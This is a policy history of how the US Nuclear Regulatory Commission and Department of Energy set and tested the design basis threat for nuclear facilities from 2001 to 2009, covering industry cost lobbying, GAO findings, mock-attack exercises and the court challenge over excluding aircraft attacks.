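A screening process that relies on demonstrated capability should handle repeated methods of attack well and new ones badly. One way to test this is to answer the staff's questions as they would have stood shortly before two attacks. The 1991 column uses the NRC's stated reasons for rejecting vehicle bombs that year, along with what the agency later learned about bomb materials.

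| Question | Vehicle bomb, in 1991 | Airliner flown into a building, in August 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had done it? | Groups in the Middle East, and one attack in the United States in 1970 | No terrorist group |
| In a stable country? | Hardly ever | No |
| How often? | Often, but mostly abroad | Never |
| How available? | Materials were on open sale | Airliners flew from every major city |
| Against a similar target? | No nuclear facility | No |

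In both cases, availability is the only criterion that clearly favours including the attack. The NRC did not yet have this screening process in 1991, but its reasons for rejecting the vehicle bomb that year closely resembled the questions its staff wrote down from 1999 onwards. Written criteria made the NRC's reasoning more consistent but did not make the agency better at anticipating a new kind of attack.

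This is a serious weakness, but there is a reasonable case for the staff's approach. People can imagine an unlimited number of attacks, so a regulator needs some basis for ruling some out. Past use of a method shows that it works and that real groups can organise it. The comparison with unstable countries is also sensible, since a militia that controls territory can assemble weapons that a hidden cell in Ohio could not.

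The staff used two methods that partly reduced their dependence on a record of completed attacks. They looked at what terrorists stored and practised with, which can reveal a capability before anyone uses it. For the boat, they also asked what size of bomb would disable the equipment. Even so, either method might not have identified the September 11 plot.

The NRC also took precautions that did not require it to predict the attacker. In 2002 it ordered plants to prepare for large fires and explosions, which the Congressional Research Service explains could come from an aircraft crash or another cause. Being able to keep a reactor cool after losing a large part of the plant helps whatever caused the loss. When the commissioners approved the revised DBT, they accepted that an attack could exceed it and that there might be no specific warning. They told the staff to keep coordinating with other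 agencies that might have to help.

### The new plans

To meet the April 2004 deadline, licensees submitted nearly 200 plans covering security, emergencies and guard training. The NRC had expected to review them in two years but finished in six months, using twenty of its own staff and twenty people from a national laboratory in Idaho. Licensees were already carrying out the plans during the review.

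An industry template helped both sides work quickly. It was meant to supply about 80 percent of each plan, but the twelve plans Wells examined consisted almost entirely of its standard wording. They said that guards would have defensive positions "where necessary", but not where the guards would be, how they would reach their positions or how long that would take. A reviewer could not tell whether the guards would arrive in time, and the NRC planned to visit at most six or seven plants to find out. GAO investigators with law enforcement experience called the plans general guidelines at best. NRC officials replied that a plan's main purpose was to commit the licensee to the rules, and that inspections and mock attacks would show whether the details worked.

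On the day it issued the revised DBT, the NRC (2003) quoted its chairman, Nils Diaz, as saying the public should be reassured that plants were "well-secured against potential threats". Wells estimated that the NRC might not be able to say with assurance until 2007 that every site could withstand the new DBT.

### What the plants built

The NRC approved longer schedules for eleven sites, often because demand from the war in Iraq had made bullet-resistant steel scarce. The others met the October 2004 deadline, and the changes were substantial. At the four sites that GAO visited, licensees had put cameras and random patrols in the outer grounds to spot attackers early. They had added fences around reactor buildings, blocked entrances and placed obstacles indoors. They had also put more guards on duty and installed armoured positions with gun ports.

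The sites defended themselves in different ways. One had a lot of open land and installed a second line of alarms far from the reactor, though the NRC did not require one. Another relied more on guards inside the plant, at points attackers would have to pass to reach their targets. Its managers chose this partly because guards posted outside on one side of the plant could have received higher doses of radiation.

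Plants built a second ring of barriers further out to defend against the larger vehicle bomb, and kept the old ring as a backup. The new barriers were steel-reinforced concrete blocks or, at one plant, boulders weighing up to seven tons. Guards searched vehicles at the outer ring and again at the inner one. During the outer search, other guards kept watch from armoured positions.

Small mistakes could undo some of this work. In one armoured position, GAO's experts found curtains blocking the view through the windows and video equipment blocking several gun ports. At another site, NRC inspectors asked for proof that the barriers were far enough away. The licensee had no engineering documents, and when it measured the distances, it found the barrier was too close to at least two structures.

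### How the NRC tested them

In 2001 the NRC did not know whether plants could defend against the adversary in the old DBT. It had tested each plant once every eight years, and GAO reviewed reports on 80 of these exercises and found the tests too easy. Wells reported that licensees had strengthened their defences for the exercises, the attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, some participants carried rubber guns, and no exercise covered the full DBT.

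The new programme began in November 2004. The NRC now tested each site every three years, used trained attackers, and replaced the rubber guns with lasers that recorded hits. By 1 November 2005 it had tested 20 of the 65 sites. By 30 March 2006 it had tested 27, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2006). That was slightly behind an even three-year pace, which would have reached about 31.

Plants generally did well, but four of the nine exercise reports that GAO read described problems. In one exercise, attackers destroyed three of the four components they were after because nothing delayed them long enough. The licensee then agreed to add locks and move its guards.

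GAO staff watched three of the new inspections, two of them at the same site, and saw several ways in which guards could do better than they would in a real attack:

- The NRC told sites 8 to 12 weeks ahead when the inspection would take place. It used the same pattern of day and night attacks each time, and the attackers usually struck soon after the agreed period began.
- During a safety check, an employee made gestures that could have shown guards which targets to expect. At another inspection, guards could see the attackers taking up positions.
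- An exercise ended as soon as the guards won, so a plant that stopped attackers outside never had to show that its inner defences worked. The industry's own association thought exercises would be more useful if the attackers could go on to challenge each layer.
- Licensees supplied the controllers, who followed the participants and ruled on what had happened. At one site these included volunteers with no background in security.

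The choice of mock attackers raised a further doubt, because the NRC let the industry association appoint the company that supplied them, and that company already provided the guards at about half of the sites. The Energy Department's inspector general had also found that the company's guards at a government site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, might have cheated in a mock attack in June 2003, allegedly by studying the plans beforehand.

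Even with these advantages, one site did badly. It had the same kinds of alarms, armoured positions and barriers as the others, and GAO's observers thought they looked impressive. But some or all of the attackers got into the protected area in all three mock attacks, and in two they reached their targets. Because the laser equipment was faulty and the controllers were poorly trained, it was unclear whether guards had "killed" them first. In those two attacks, once guards had accounted for the number of attackers in the DBT, they moved indoors from the posts covering a hole that the attackers had made in the perimeter. They had treated the assumed number as the actual number, and in a real attack one more attacker could have entered through the hole.

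Before its inspectors left, the NRC made the licensee install more equipment and scheduled another inspection. Over the next six months the licensee spent $37 million on improvements. It raised armoured positions that had stood at ground level, demolished several buildings that could have hidden attackers, and moved more guards close to the vital equipment. At the second inspection, the NRC concluded that the site had adequately defended itself against an attack like the one in the DBT.

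## 2003 to 2008: the dispute over what defence should cost and who should pay

The licensee that spent $37 million after doing badly in its mock attacks was an extreme case, but every plant paid for the revised DBT. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry, told GAO that plants had spent over $1.2 billion on security since September 11, or about $18 million for each of the 65 sites. The figure came from a survey and covered spending up to June 2004, four months before the new security plans had to be in force, so the final total was probably higher. On the NRC's estimates, the 1994 vehicle barriers could have cost at most about a fifth of NEI's figure, before adjusting for inflation.

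NEI had tried to limit the bill while the NRC was still drafting the DBT. In early 2003 it sent the NRC estimates for two adversary characteristics that it wanted removed:

| Characteristic | Initial cost per site | Yearly cost per site | Cost if all 65 sites paid the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular weapon | $1 million to $7 million | up to $2 million | $65 million to $455 million, plus up to $130 million a year |
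| An insider who joins the attack | $2 million to $8 million | $5 million | $130 million to $520 million, plus $325 million a year |

On these figures, four years of extra staff to guard against insiders would have cost about as much as plants had spent on security since September 11. NEI was arguing against both requirements, so its estimates are unlikely to be too low.

### How four items changed

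When the NRC sent out its draft DBT in January 2003, it asked the industry what a private guard force could reasonably defend against, what each measure would cost and how long it would take. The threat assessment staff collected the answers while they were still analysing intelligence. In April they sent the commissioners a final draft, with a summary of the comments and of NEI's cost estimates. The industry could therefore influence the DBT first through the staff and then through the commissioners.

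| Item | NEI's comment on the January draft | Staff's April recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Too large | Cut to the size NEI proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | Remove several | Removed several, but kept at least one that NEI opposed | Removed two more |
| Weight each attacker carries | No objection that GAO reports | A figure based on professional judgement | Lowered |
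| Insider who joins the attack | Remove | Kept | Kept, but plants could reduce the likelihood by screening employees |

NEI argued for a smaller vehicle bomb than the one in the January draft. It considered an attack with the larger bomb improbable and thought the authorities would probably detect one. It also pointed out that some sites lacked the land to put barriers as far out as the larger bomb required. The staff then adopted NEI's figure, explaining that attackers had rarely used bombs as large as the one in the draft and that including it would not be reasonable or practical.

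One commissioner still wanted plants to defend against the larger bomb, but suggested exempting sites without enough land and having them defend against a smaller one. The NRC would then have described the same threat for every plant while admitting that some could not fully defend against it. The majority preferred to require every plant to defend against a smaller bomb.

NEI argued that one of the disputed weapons would make the bullet-resistant shielding at plants obsolete. It also argued that these weapons and the larger bomb were typical of an enemy of the United States, and the 1967 rule made defence against such an enemy the government's responsibility. The staff removed a number of the weapons, either because attackers had rarely used them in armed assaults or because terrorists had seldom used them, even though they were widely available and violent criminals in the United States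 did use them. Yet the staff recommended some of the same weapons for the DBT that covers facilities holding material for a nuclear bomb, so they evidently thought that some terrorists could get them.

NEI opposed including one weapon, but the staff kept it because terrorists had used it extensively around the world since the 1970s. The commissioners removed it, along with another that the staff had recommended. They gave no reason in the memorandum recording their decision, but GAO found several in their individual votes. One commissioner thought the weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that the intelligence showed a growing possibility of their use but wanted to know whether a private force could reasonably defend against them. A third voted to keep both and told GAO that defending against one of them was affordable. The commissioners also ordered a study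 of what defending against one of the two weapons would involve and cost, but they removed that weapon from the DBT before they had the results.

Cost was less obviously a factor in deciding how much weight each attacker was assumed to carry. The commissioners who wanted more study asked about the attackers rather than the plants, specifically whether a heavier load would slow the attackers down. A lower limit still made the plants' task easier, because each assumed attacker had less explosive and fewer tools.

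NEI had the least success in arguing against including the insider in the DBT. It said that plants had already tightened the rules on who could enter unescorted, and that it had found no cost-effective defence against an employee who turned violent. The staff kept the insider in anyway. The commissioners agreed, but let plants rely partly on screening, which was presumably much cheaper than the extra personnel NEI had priced at $5 million per site per year.

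The commissioners also said they expected a period of "regulatory stability", with no major new security requirements, so that plants could adjust. The staff were to keep reporting on capabilities outside the DBT.

### GAO's findings and the NRC's reply

GAO found that the process created the appearance that the NRC had made changes to suit what the industry considered feasible, when the intelligence had not changed. It did not find that the industry had dictated the DBT. The head of the threat assessment staff said that none of the changes was based solely on the industry's views, and other officials attributed them to further analysis and internal review.

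Both accounts could be true. When evidence is this thin, an analyst who hears that a bomb is impossible to defend against may sincerely come to find a smaller one more plausible. The strongest sign of influence is that the staff's final figure for the vehicle bomb matched NEI's. But the staff also kept the insider requirement, which had the highest yearly cost in NEI's estimates, and this is the best evidence against influence.

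The NRC said it had deliberately collected comments during the analysis to save time after September 11, and had since gone back to finishing its analysis before collecting them. GAO wanted a stricter separation because threat assessment is continuous, so analysts who meet the industry after finishing one assessment are already working on the next. GAO's first recommendation was that a different office handle comments from the industry and others.

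GAO's other main finding was that the commissioners had not explained how they decided what a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend against, or whether the cost to plants or the help available from police should count. The commissioners had said that such a force could not reasonably be expected to defend against every threat, and that some threats were primarily the government's responsibility. GAO agreed that they were entitled to make this judgement. The commissioners had asked the NRC's lawyers for a paper on what makes an attack characteristic of an enemy of the United States. The lawyers wrote an analysis, but not a paper for the commissioners to approve. GAO recommended that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria, including the factors they would consider and how they would weigh them.

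Luis Reyes, the NRC's executive director for operations, replied in February 2006 that the commission rejected "any implication of arbitrariness". He argued that the commissioners' written votes and the accompanying memoranda explained their decisions well enough, and that detailed criteria could unduly restrict their judgement. This is a fair objection to a rigid formula, since a fixed limit on cost, for example, might force the commissioners to leave out a weapon they considered a serious danger. GAO answered that it wanted only general criteria, and that the votes showed commissioners using different ones. Because the DBT's details are secret, published criteria would also be among the few parts of the decision that outsiders could examine.

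The NRC later adopted most of the first recommendation. According to GAO, the NRC's threat assessment branch now gives senior managers an initial assessment before it considers any comments on a proposed revision. Another branch evaluates those comments before the threat assessment branch considers them.

GAO also marked the recommendation on criteria as implemented, but on weaker grounds. It cited the NRC's public DBT rule of March 2007, which clarified that the 1967 rule concerned attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. This helps to define an enemy of the United States, but it doesn't explain how the commissioners should decide whether some other attack is too much for a private guard force, the test they had applied to the disputed weapons.

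### The industry's case and its critics' case

NEI could point to a large and visible security effort at the plants. Its vice president, Marvin Fertel, described the new barriers and extra patrols to a House subcommittee in April 2006, according to INDY Week, a North Carolina newspaper. Private guards also may not use all the offensive tactics that soldiers can, so the commissioners specified that a plant need not "defeat" an attack, only prevent attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment. NRC and intelligence officials knew of no specific current plan to attack a nuclear plant. Nuclear companies also had security duties that owners of other dangerous sites did not. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004) reported that in March 2003 no federal law explicitly required chemical plants even to assess how vulnerable they were to terrorists, so a power company could reasonably ask why it should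 pay to defend against rare weapons.

The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, thought the NRC had approached the problem backwards. Its executive director, Danielle Brian, told the same subcommittee that security professionals should first determine the threat and then work out what was needed to meet it (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*). If private guards could not meet it, she said, the government should step in at the industry's expense. The NRC had instead removed the weapons from the DBT, and nobody else had taken responsibility for defending against them.

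This gap is serious because outside help would arrive too late. Brian cited Energy Department estimates that a police tactical team would need an hour and a half to two hours to assemble, reach a site and start fighting, while the attack would be decided in three to eight minutes. The guards on site would therefore have to fight off the attack, whoever is formally responsible for defending against it. Brian also mocked the idea that guards could ask attackers for their passports to find out whether they were enemies of the United States.

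Brian was too hard on the commissioners when she blamed them for reducing the size of the vehicle bomb, because the staff had already reduced it before the vote.

The two sides disagreed less about attackers than their language suggests. NEI disputed the likelihood of a very large vehicle bomb, but much of its case concerned cost, land and the limits of private guards. POGO accepted that some attacks might be too much for a private force. The two sides disagreed mainly over who should deal with those attacks and who should pay.

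### Two questions in one document

The NRC used the DBT to answer both what attackers could do and what a company must be able to stop. These questions need different evidence. New intelligence about attackers could refute the claim that terrorists rarely use very large vehicle bombs, but the claim that some sites have too little land would hold however often terrorists used them.

The NRC's reason for excluding a weapon affects what should happen next. If attackers are unlikely to have the weapon, the remaining risk may be small. If the NRC excludes the same weapon because defending against it costs too much, the risk is as large as before, and police or the military need to know that they are now responsible for it. The NRC should reconsider the first kind of exclusion when there is new intelligence, and the second when defence becomes cheaper.

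A cleaner procedure would begin with a threat assessment that ignores cost. The commissioners would then decide which of those threats licensees must defend against, and record who is responsible for the rest. GAO's recommendations would have achieved most of this, but didn't require the NRC to assign the remaining threats to anyone. Brian's proposal did, and it also settled who would pay. But a written list of attacks that plants can't stop would be very useful to an attacker, so the NRC would have to keep it secret.

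The questions can't be separated completely. Screening employees, for instance, costs the plant money, but it also changes how likely an insider is to help attackers.

### The Department of Energy's stricter threat

The Department of Energy owns the sites that make and store nuclear weapons, and it pays contractors to run and guard them. Brian argued that the department had a stricter DBT than the NRC because no industry was lobbying it. She pointed out that its guards were a private force too, so the commissioners' test of what a private force can reasonably do must depend on how many guards there are, what equipment they have and who pays for it, as well as on who employs them.

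NRC officials replied that the two DBTs were not comparable because thieves who want a nuclear weapon have to fight their way out as well as in, while saboteurs willing to die only have to get in. Brian answered that the worst attack on a weapons site would also be a suicide attack, in which terrorists build a crude nuclear bomb from the material they find and set it off on the spot.

The two fuel factories in Erwin and Lynchburg are a better comparison because they hold uranium that could be used in a weapon, so the difference between theft and sabotage cannot explain a weaker DBT there. According to POGO's *GAO Report*, GAO confirmed in September 2007 that the NRC's DBT for these factories was much weaker than the Energy Department's for the same kind of material.

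The department still faced pressure over money. Its DBT traditionally followed the Postulated Threat, a classified estimate by the intelligence agencies of who might attack nuclear weapons sites. The agencies had planned to finish a new edition by April 2002 but did not release it until January 2003, partly because they disagreed about the size of future threats and the resources needed to meet them. The department had the same argument over its own DBT, which took 21 months to complete. GAO reported that some officials called the result the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford to defend against. An internal study suggested that budgets had influenced earlier DBTs too.

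The May 2003 DBT assumed more attackers than its 1999 predecessor, but usually fewer than the intelligence estimate. Only sites and operations that handled complete nuclear weapons had to prepare for a force near the lower end of the estimate. Other sites with plutonium or highly enriched uranium prepared for about as many attackers as in the early 1980s.

Department officials said the estimate applied only to complete weapons, described the worst case worldwide over ten years, and did not reflect the greater difficulty terrorists would face operating in the United States. GAO noted that the estimate explicitly covered the material as well as the weapons, and that the 2003 edition had dropped an earlier distinction between attacks at home and abroad. The officials' argument that the estimate was a guide and not a policy was stronger, since the document left decisions about risk to policymakers.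 Because the estimate was separate from the DBT, GAO could see how far the department had departed from it. The NRC had no such benchmark, since it considered the Postulated Threat inapplicable to commercial facilities.

### Rising costs and moving deadlines

The department went on to revise its policy several times:

| Date | Change | Deadline for sites |
|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | More attackers than in 1999 | End of September 2006 |
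| October 2004 | Substantially more attackers | October 2008 |
| November 2005 | About a quarter fewer attackers at most sites, according to POGO | 2008 |
| August 2008 | A graded policy replaces the DBT | Not public |

The department's budgets for fiscal 2003 and 2004 contained no money for the new DBT. For fiscal 2005 it requested $134 million, but its officials thought the figures behind the request were poor, because most sites had not yet worked out what they needed. Most sites expected to take two to five years to comply, if they had enough money.

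GAO concluded that sites unable to meet the 2003 DBT should be considered at higher risk than they had been under the old one. The department calculates risk by comparing the attackers' capabilities with the site's defences, so the new DBT alone could raise a site's calculated risk. The memorandum introducing the DBT said that it took effect immediately but that sites would carry out much of it in fiscal 2005 and 2006. Many sites took this to mean that inspectors would judge them by the 1999 version until then. In September 2003 the department made clear that new and restarted operations had to comply at once.

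The Department of Energy issued a much tougher DBT in October 2004, after criticism from GAO and Congress and a new review of intelligence. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2005) examined five of the department's sites that did energy research and environmental clean-up. Security officials there estimated that compliance might cost an additional $384 million to $584 million over several years. The department's security request for those sites in fiscal 2006 was just over $300 million.

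GAO interviewed 105 guards at the five sites. Sixty-five rated their force's readiness as high, but 74 were not at all confident that they could defeat the attackers in the 2004 DBT. Some expected to be outgunned and overwhelmed. The department planned to turn its guards into an "elite force" modelled on the military's special forces, and considered making them federal employees. Under its preliminary plans, it would not get the full benefit until fiscal 2010, well after the October 2008 deadline.

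A cheaper way to meet a stricter DBT is to defend fewer places. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the department planned to move material from three widely separated areas into one, which would free more than 100 guards for other work and could save over $100 million. Transport and storage problems delayed a plan to send most of the material at the Hanford Site in Washington state to Savannah River, and Hanford faced about $85 million a year in additional security costs while it waited. Power companies had much less scope for such savings because they can't move a working reactor.

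In November 2005 the department reduced the design basis threat again. POGO attributed the reduction to budget pressure and said it did not apply to the Pantex weapons assembly plant in Texas or to the convoys that carry weapons and material. Even with the lower requirement, five of 11 sites were certain to miss their deadlines, some by many years, according to a GAO briefing described in The Tech's *World and Nation* (2007).

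In March 2008 the department's security chief, Glenn Podonsky, told Congress that the 2005 DBT relied on "rather dated" intelligence, the trade journalist Lobsenz reported. In his view, the assumed threat had become outdated before all the sites had met the standard. A month later, guards at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California failed to stop a mock attack based on the much weaker 2003 DBT. The department had already exempted Livermore from the 2005 version because it planned to remove the laboratory's plutonium and enriched uranium by 2012 and had decided that expensive improvements were not worthwhile for the remaining years.

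On 12 August 2008, the Department of Energy replaced the DBT with its classified *Graded Security Protection (GSP) Policy* (2008). POGO's *In the Midst of Nuclear Weapons Site Security Test Failures* (2008) cites sources who expected requirements to vary more between sites and to fall at some. It concludes that "When DOE can't meet its own rules, it changes the rules." Lobsenz's sources instead said the policy came partly from new intelligence, which gave a better picture of the threat to each site.

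The missed deadlines and exemptions make POGO's explanation plausible, but they don't rule out the other explanation, and the public cannot compare the policy with the intelligence. A graded policy is defensible in principle, because a stolen warhead and a damaged research reactor would have very different consequences, but it is harder to defend when two sites hold the same material. GAO had objected in 2004 that terrorists might cause a nuclear explosion at some sites with the lower requirement, and POGO made a similar complaint in 2008. The Department of Energy later cancelled the graded policy and returned to the old name with *DOE O 470.3C, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Order*, which is also classified.

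## 2005 to 2009: secrecy, the public rule and the excluded aircraft attack

The NRC issued the April 2003 DBT as an order, without asking for public comment. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and a local California group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, sued because the NRC had in effect revised a regulation without following the required procedure. According to Public Citizen, the case became moot when the NRC agreed to write a public rule. In July 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap petitioned for a much tougher DBT, and in August 2005 Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which required the NRC to revise the DBT. The NRC published its proposal on 7 November 2005 and the final rule on 19 March 2007, almost four years after the 2003 order.

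### A public rule with secret numbers

In its proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted that the public had "a vital stake" in plant security and a right to comment on it, but argued that publishing the weapons, bomb sizes and number of attackers would help someone plan an attack. It therefore kept the DBT divided between a public regulation (10 CFR 73.1) and "adversary characteristics documents" containing those details, which only people with clearance and a need to know may read. After one of its regular threat reviews, the NRC can change the details without amending the regulation, as long as they still fit its wording.

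The final rule made the wording looser:

| Attribute (sabotage) | Before 2007 | From 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | "several persons" | "an adversary force" that can attack as one group, several groups or separate individuals |
| Weapons | "up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons | "including" hand-held automatic weapons |
| Inside help | "a knowledgeable individual" | "knowledgeable inside assistance" |
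| Vehicles | one four-wheel-drive land vehicle | land and water vehicles |

The old text was vague, but it set some upper limits. The phrase "up to and including" automatic weapons ruled out anything heavier, and the reference to one individual ruled out more than one. After 2007 the public text described more kinds of attack, but only the protected documents gave the limits.

The NRC received 919 comments. Most were about attacks from the air, which the public proposal left out. Some commenters wanted plants to defend against 19 attackers, as on September 11, and others against as many as two dozen in several groups. The NRC's number was secret, so they could not tell whether it was higher or lower than theirs.

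The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) answered them by describing its method. It had analysed the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks, including the few very large ones, and had studied attacks on protected sites and terrorists' training manuals. An outsider can see from this that the method was reasonable, but not whether the NRC applied it well.

The draft of the final notice included an assurance that the undisclosed capabilities were "indeed substantial". Commissioner Gregory Jaczko struck out the phrase, according to the commissioners' votes in NRC's *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007). In the published notice, the commission says only that it believes the capabilities "are appropriate".

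### The charge of secret rulemaking

Several commenters objected that the NRC could now change what plants had to do without telling anyone. The NRC replied that the protected documents were guidance, which an agency may write without public comment, and were not legally enforceable. It said the regulation contained everything a licensee had to obey.

This is hard to accept in full. The regulation requires a defence against "a land vehicle bomb assault" but gives no weight of explosive. If a plant's barriers would protect it from a car bomb but not from a large truck bomb, nobody can tell whether it complies without looking up the weight. The mock attackers in force-on-force exercises follow the same numbers. However, the critics had no safe way to publish the numbers, and a rule that fixed them would have been slower to revise.

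The industry also disliked the arrangement. Its representatives wanted the NRC to make the protected documents part of the regulation, so that licensees would have a say whenever the numbers changed. The NRC refused because this might have forced it to disclose the documents, but it agreed to write an evaluation when a change in the threat led it to change the numbers.

The commenters also complained about unequal access. While the comment period was still open, the NRC gave the draft documents to NEI and to the states of New Jersey and Illinois, all of which had clearance. The NRC replied that NEI needed the documents to help plants design their defences, and that the NRC had received no private comments on the rule. The staff's draft of this reply also acknowledged that the NRC had shared the documents partly "to get specific comments", and that extending the comment period at the same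 time had caused some confusion. The published version omitted both admissions. Commenting on the guidance is legally different from commenting on the rule, but the guidance contained the numbers that the other commenters most wanted to influence.

### The twelve factors and the final rule

In the Energy Policy Act, Congress told the NRC to consider twelve factors. The NRC took this to mean that it had to consider each factor but did not have to include it in the rule.

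| Factor | What the NRC did |
|---|---|
| 1. The events of September 11 | Added several groups, several entry points and attackers "willing to kill or be killed" |
| 2. Physical, cyber, biochemical and other threats | Added a cyberattack; kept incapacitating agents |
| 3. Several coordinated teams with many members | Added several groups; kept the number secret |
| 4. Help from several employees | Removed the reference to a single insider |
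| 5. Suicide attacks | Covered by "willing to kill or be killed" |
| 6. Attacks by water and air | Added boats and boat bombs; rejected air attacks |
| 7. Large explosives and modern weapons | Removed the public limit on weapons; kept sizes secret |
| 8. Detailed knowledge of the plant | Added attackers who know which equipment to target |
| 9. Long-lasting fires | Treated them as a result of an attack and dealt with them in other orders |
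| 10. Attacks on shipments of used fuel | Left to a separate order and a future rule |
| 11. Emergency planning | Left to separate programmes |
| 12. Theft of nuclear material | Kept a separate DBT for theft |

Most of this was already in the 2003 order. The NRC said existing plants would not need to change their approved security plans, so the public was commenting on defences that owners had already paid for. The NRC's only substantive change between the proposal and the final rule was to explicitly name cyberattacks, which it had already ordered licensees to consider in 2002.

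Commenters also pointed out that the proposal's description of attackers operating "as one or more teams" could be read as letting a plant choose between preparing for one team and preparing for several. The NRC clarified the final text to require plants to prepare for both, though it said it had always meant this.

The NRC rejected several larger proposals. One was to replace private guards with federal ones. The NRC estimated that this would require more than 7,000 new federal workers and might cost over $1 billion a year, and it worried that a plant would then have two chains of command in an emergency. Another proposal was to define exactly where a company's responsibility ended and the government's began. The NRC considered a fixed boundary "neither possible nor desirable" and preferred to have companies, police and federal agencies plan their responses together.

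The lack of a boundary left a gap. The NRC explained that the DBT depends on what attackers can do, not who they are, so a large terrorist group could exceed it without being an enemy of the United States. It still expected guards to fight such a group, with help from whichever authorities could provide it.

Commissioner Edward McGaffigan argued that plants could do this. About 8,000 security officers worked at 64 sites, or 125 per site and 25 per shift. They would fight from protected positions, so attackers would probably need several times as many people to be confident of winning. Like the NRC's staff in 2003, he thought the authorities would be more likely to detect a group of that size. These are good reasons to expect some margin above the DBT, but NRC exercises did not normally measure it.

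### Jaczko's partial dissent

Jaczko approved most of the rule but voted against two parts. He wanted the text to make clear that attackers might use more than one vehicle bomb, because press reports had described such attacks overseas. He also wanted it to allow for attackers who arrive by air and then fight on the ground, in case intelligence ever showed that this was realistic. The other four commissioners approved the rule without these changes.

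Jaczko objected that the wording might prevent the NRC from acting on future intelligence without a new rule. He did not claim that the agency was ignoring existing intelligence. His objection shows the limit of the two-layer design. The NRC can quickly raise a number in a protected document, but it needs another rulemaking to add a kind of attack that is missing from the public text.

He also asked for two things outside the rule. One was a public policy on how the commission chooses adversary characteristics, which GAO had also recommended. The other was a clear definition of an enemy of the United States, followed by federal plans for defending plants against threats greater than those companies had to handle. He suggested regional police teams modelled on the urban search and rescue teams that the government sends to collapsed buildings. The police teams would train at nuclear plants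 and could defend or retake one.

Jaczko thought that cost should not determine what a private guard force has to do. He set the limit at the point where the government would have to promote private paramilitary forces. That test is clearer than what a company can "reasonably" be expected to defend against, though people could still disagree about particular weapons.

### When a regulator may count the cost

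The NRC's backfit rule protects the owners of existing plants from costly changes in requirements. The NRC must normally show that a new requirement will substantially increase protection and is worth its cost. It does not have to show this if a plant needs the change to reach adequate protection, or if the NRC is defining or redefining what level of protection counts as adequate.

A federal appeals court in Washington decided the leading case, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, in 1987. *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, summarises the ruling. The NRC may not consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate, but it may weigh cost when requiring more than that. It may also consider how serious the risks are and accept some risk, since adequate protection is not absolute protection. In a second decision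 in 1989, the Washington court let the NRC decide what is adequate case by case, using its technical judgement instead of a formula.

The legal label therefore affects whether the NRC weighs cost against benefit. In 1994 the NRC treated vehicle barriers as an extra precaution, so it had to make that comparison. It made none in 2007 because it declared that the revised DBT redefined adequate protection. An industry commenter complained that the NRC had not supported this declaration with a documented evaluation. The NRC cited the higher threat that had led to the 2003 order, the intelligence it had received since then, and its experience carrying out the order. Those reasons support a tougher DBT, but they do not explain why the NRC chose the level it did.

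Cost could still influence the details. The NRC insisted that it had not defined the DBT by cost, but said that decisions in the protected documents "may involve" comparing the cost of different ways to meet a requirement. If two fences stop the same truck, choosing the cheaper one doesn't weaken protection. But the same documents set the size of the truck's bomb, and GAO had found that the staff reduced it to the size NEI proposed. Outsiders had some reason to suspect that cost had affected the level of protection, but they couldn't see the documents to check.

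### The petition for shields

The Committee to Bridge the Gap petitioned the NRC to base the DBT on the capabilities terrorists had shown on September 11, with a margin of safety. It also asked the NRC to require plants to build "beamhenges", rings of steel beams linked by cables and netting, which would stand some distance from important buildings and break up an airliner before it reached them. About 820 of the 919 comments on the 2005 proposal supported these shields or something similar.

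The NRC refused, arguing that only the military should have the weapons to shoot down an airliner. Guards would have very little time to identify a hostile aircraft and get permission to fire, and they might harm people living nearby. The NRC also argued that the government had made hijacking harder with reinforced cockpit doors, more air marshals and better passenger screening.

The NRC relied on limiting the damage if an aircraft got through, mainly under its 2002 order that plants prepare for large fires and explosions. When inspectors found significant differences between plants, the NRC circulated a list of best practices, inspected every plant again in 2005 and ordered further measures in June 2006. It also commissioned detailed engineering studies of a few plants, which it said showed a low likelihood that an airliner would both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity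 to affect the public. The NRC said operators would have time to respond if there was a release.

The first argument is convincing about missiles, which require permission to fire and could shoot down the wrong aircraft, but it doesn't apply to steel-frame shields. The case against these shields, known as beamhenges, therefore depends on the damage-limiting measures and on the studies, whose details the NRC kept secret.

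McGaffigan added that the DBT describes attackers guards can fight, so barriers belonged in a different regulation. He also thought shields would give "almost no additional protection at exorbitant cost". He wrote that an aircraft attack would in most cases be a very expensive industrial accident that released no radiation. The military had agreed to warn plants of a diverted aircraft, which would let operators put the reactor into its safest state before impact. He gave no figures for the shields' cost or the protection they would add.

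Jaczko did not oppose leaving aircraft impacts out of the DBT either, because existing plants had plans for large fires and explosions, but he thought new plants should be able to withstand an airliner.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace challenged the final rule in the Ninth Circuit, where New York joined them and California supported them. The challengers argued that the NRC had invented the "reasonable" private force as a new limit, that the rule did not provide adequate protection because it left out air attacks, and that the NRC had improperly relied on secret information.

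On 24 July 2009 the court rejected the challenge two to one. Judge Cynthia Holcomb Hall wrote that the NRC had always considered what private guards could fight, even if it had never set this out in one place. Guards can shoot at the driver of a truck, but a crashed airliner leaves no surviving attackers to fight, so it is more like a missile. Airliners are also much scarcer and more closely regulated than trucks or boats.

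Hall accepted that plants could have adequate protection against aircraft even though the DBT excluded aircraft attacks, because other agencies would prevent most attacks and measures at the plants would probably limit the harm from the rest. Quoting an earlier decision by another court, she wrote that relying on other agencies was "not equivalent to ignoring the risk". Congress had told the NRC to consider air attacks but had not required it to include them in the DBT. The first factor on Congress's list was "the events of September 11, 2001", so Congress could not have meant the list as a set of threats to copy into the rule.

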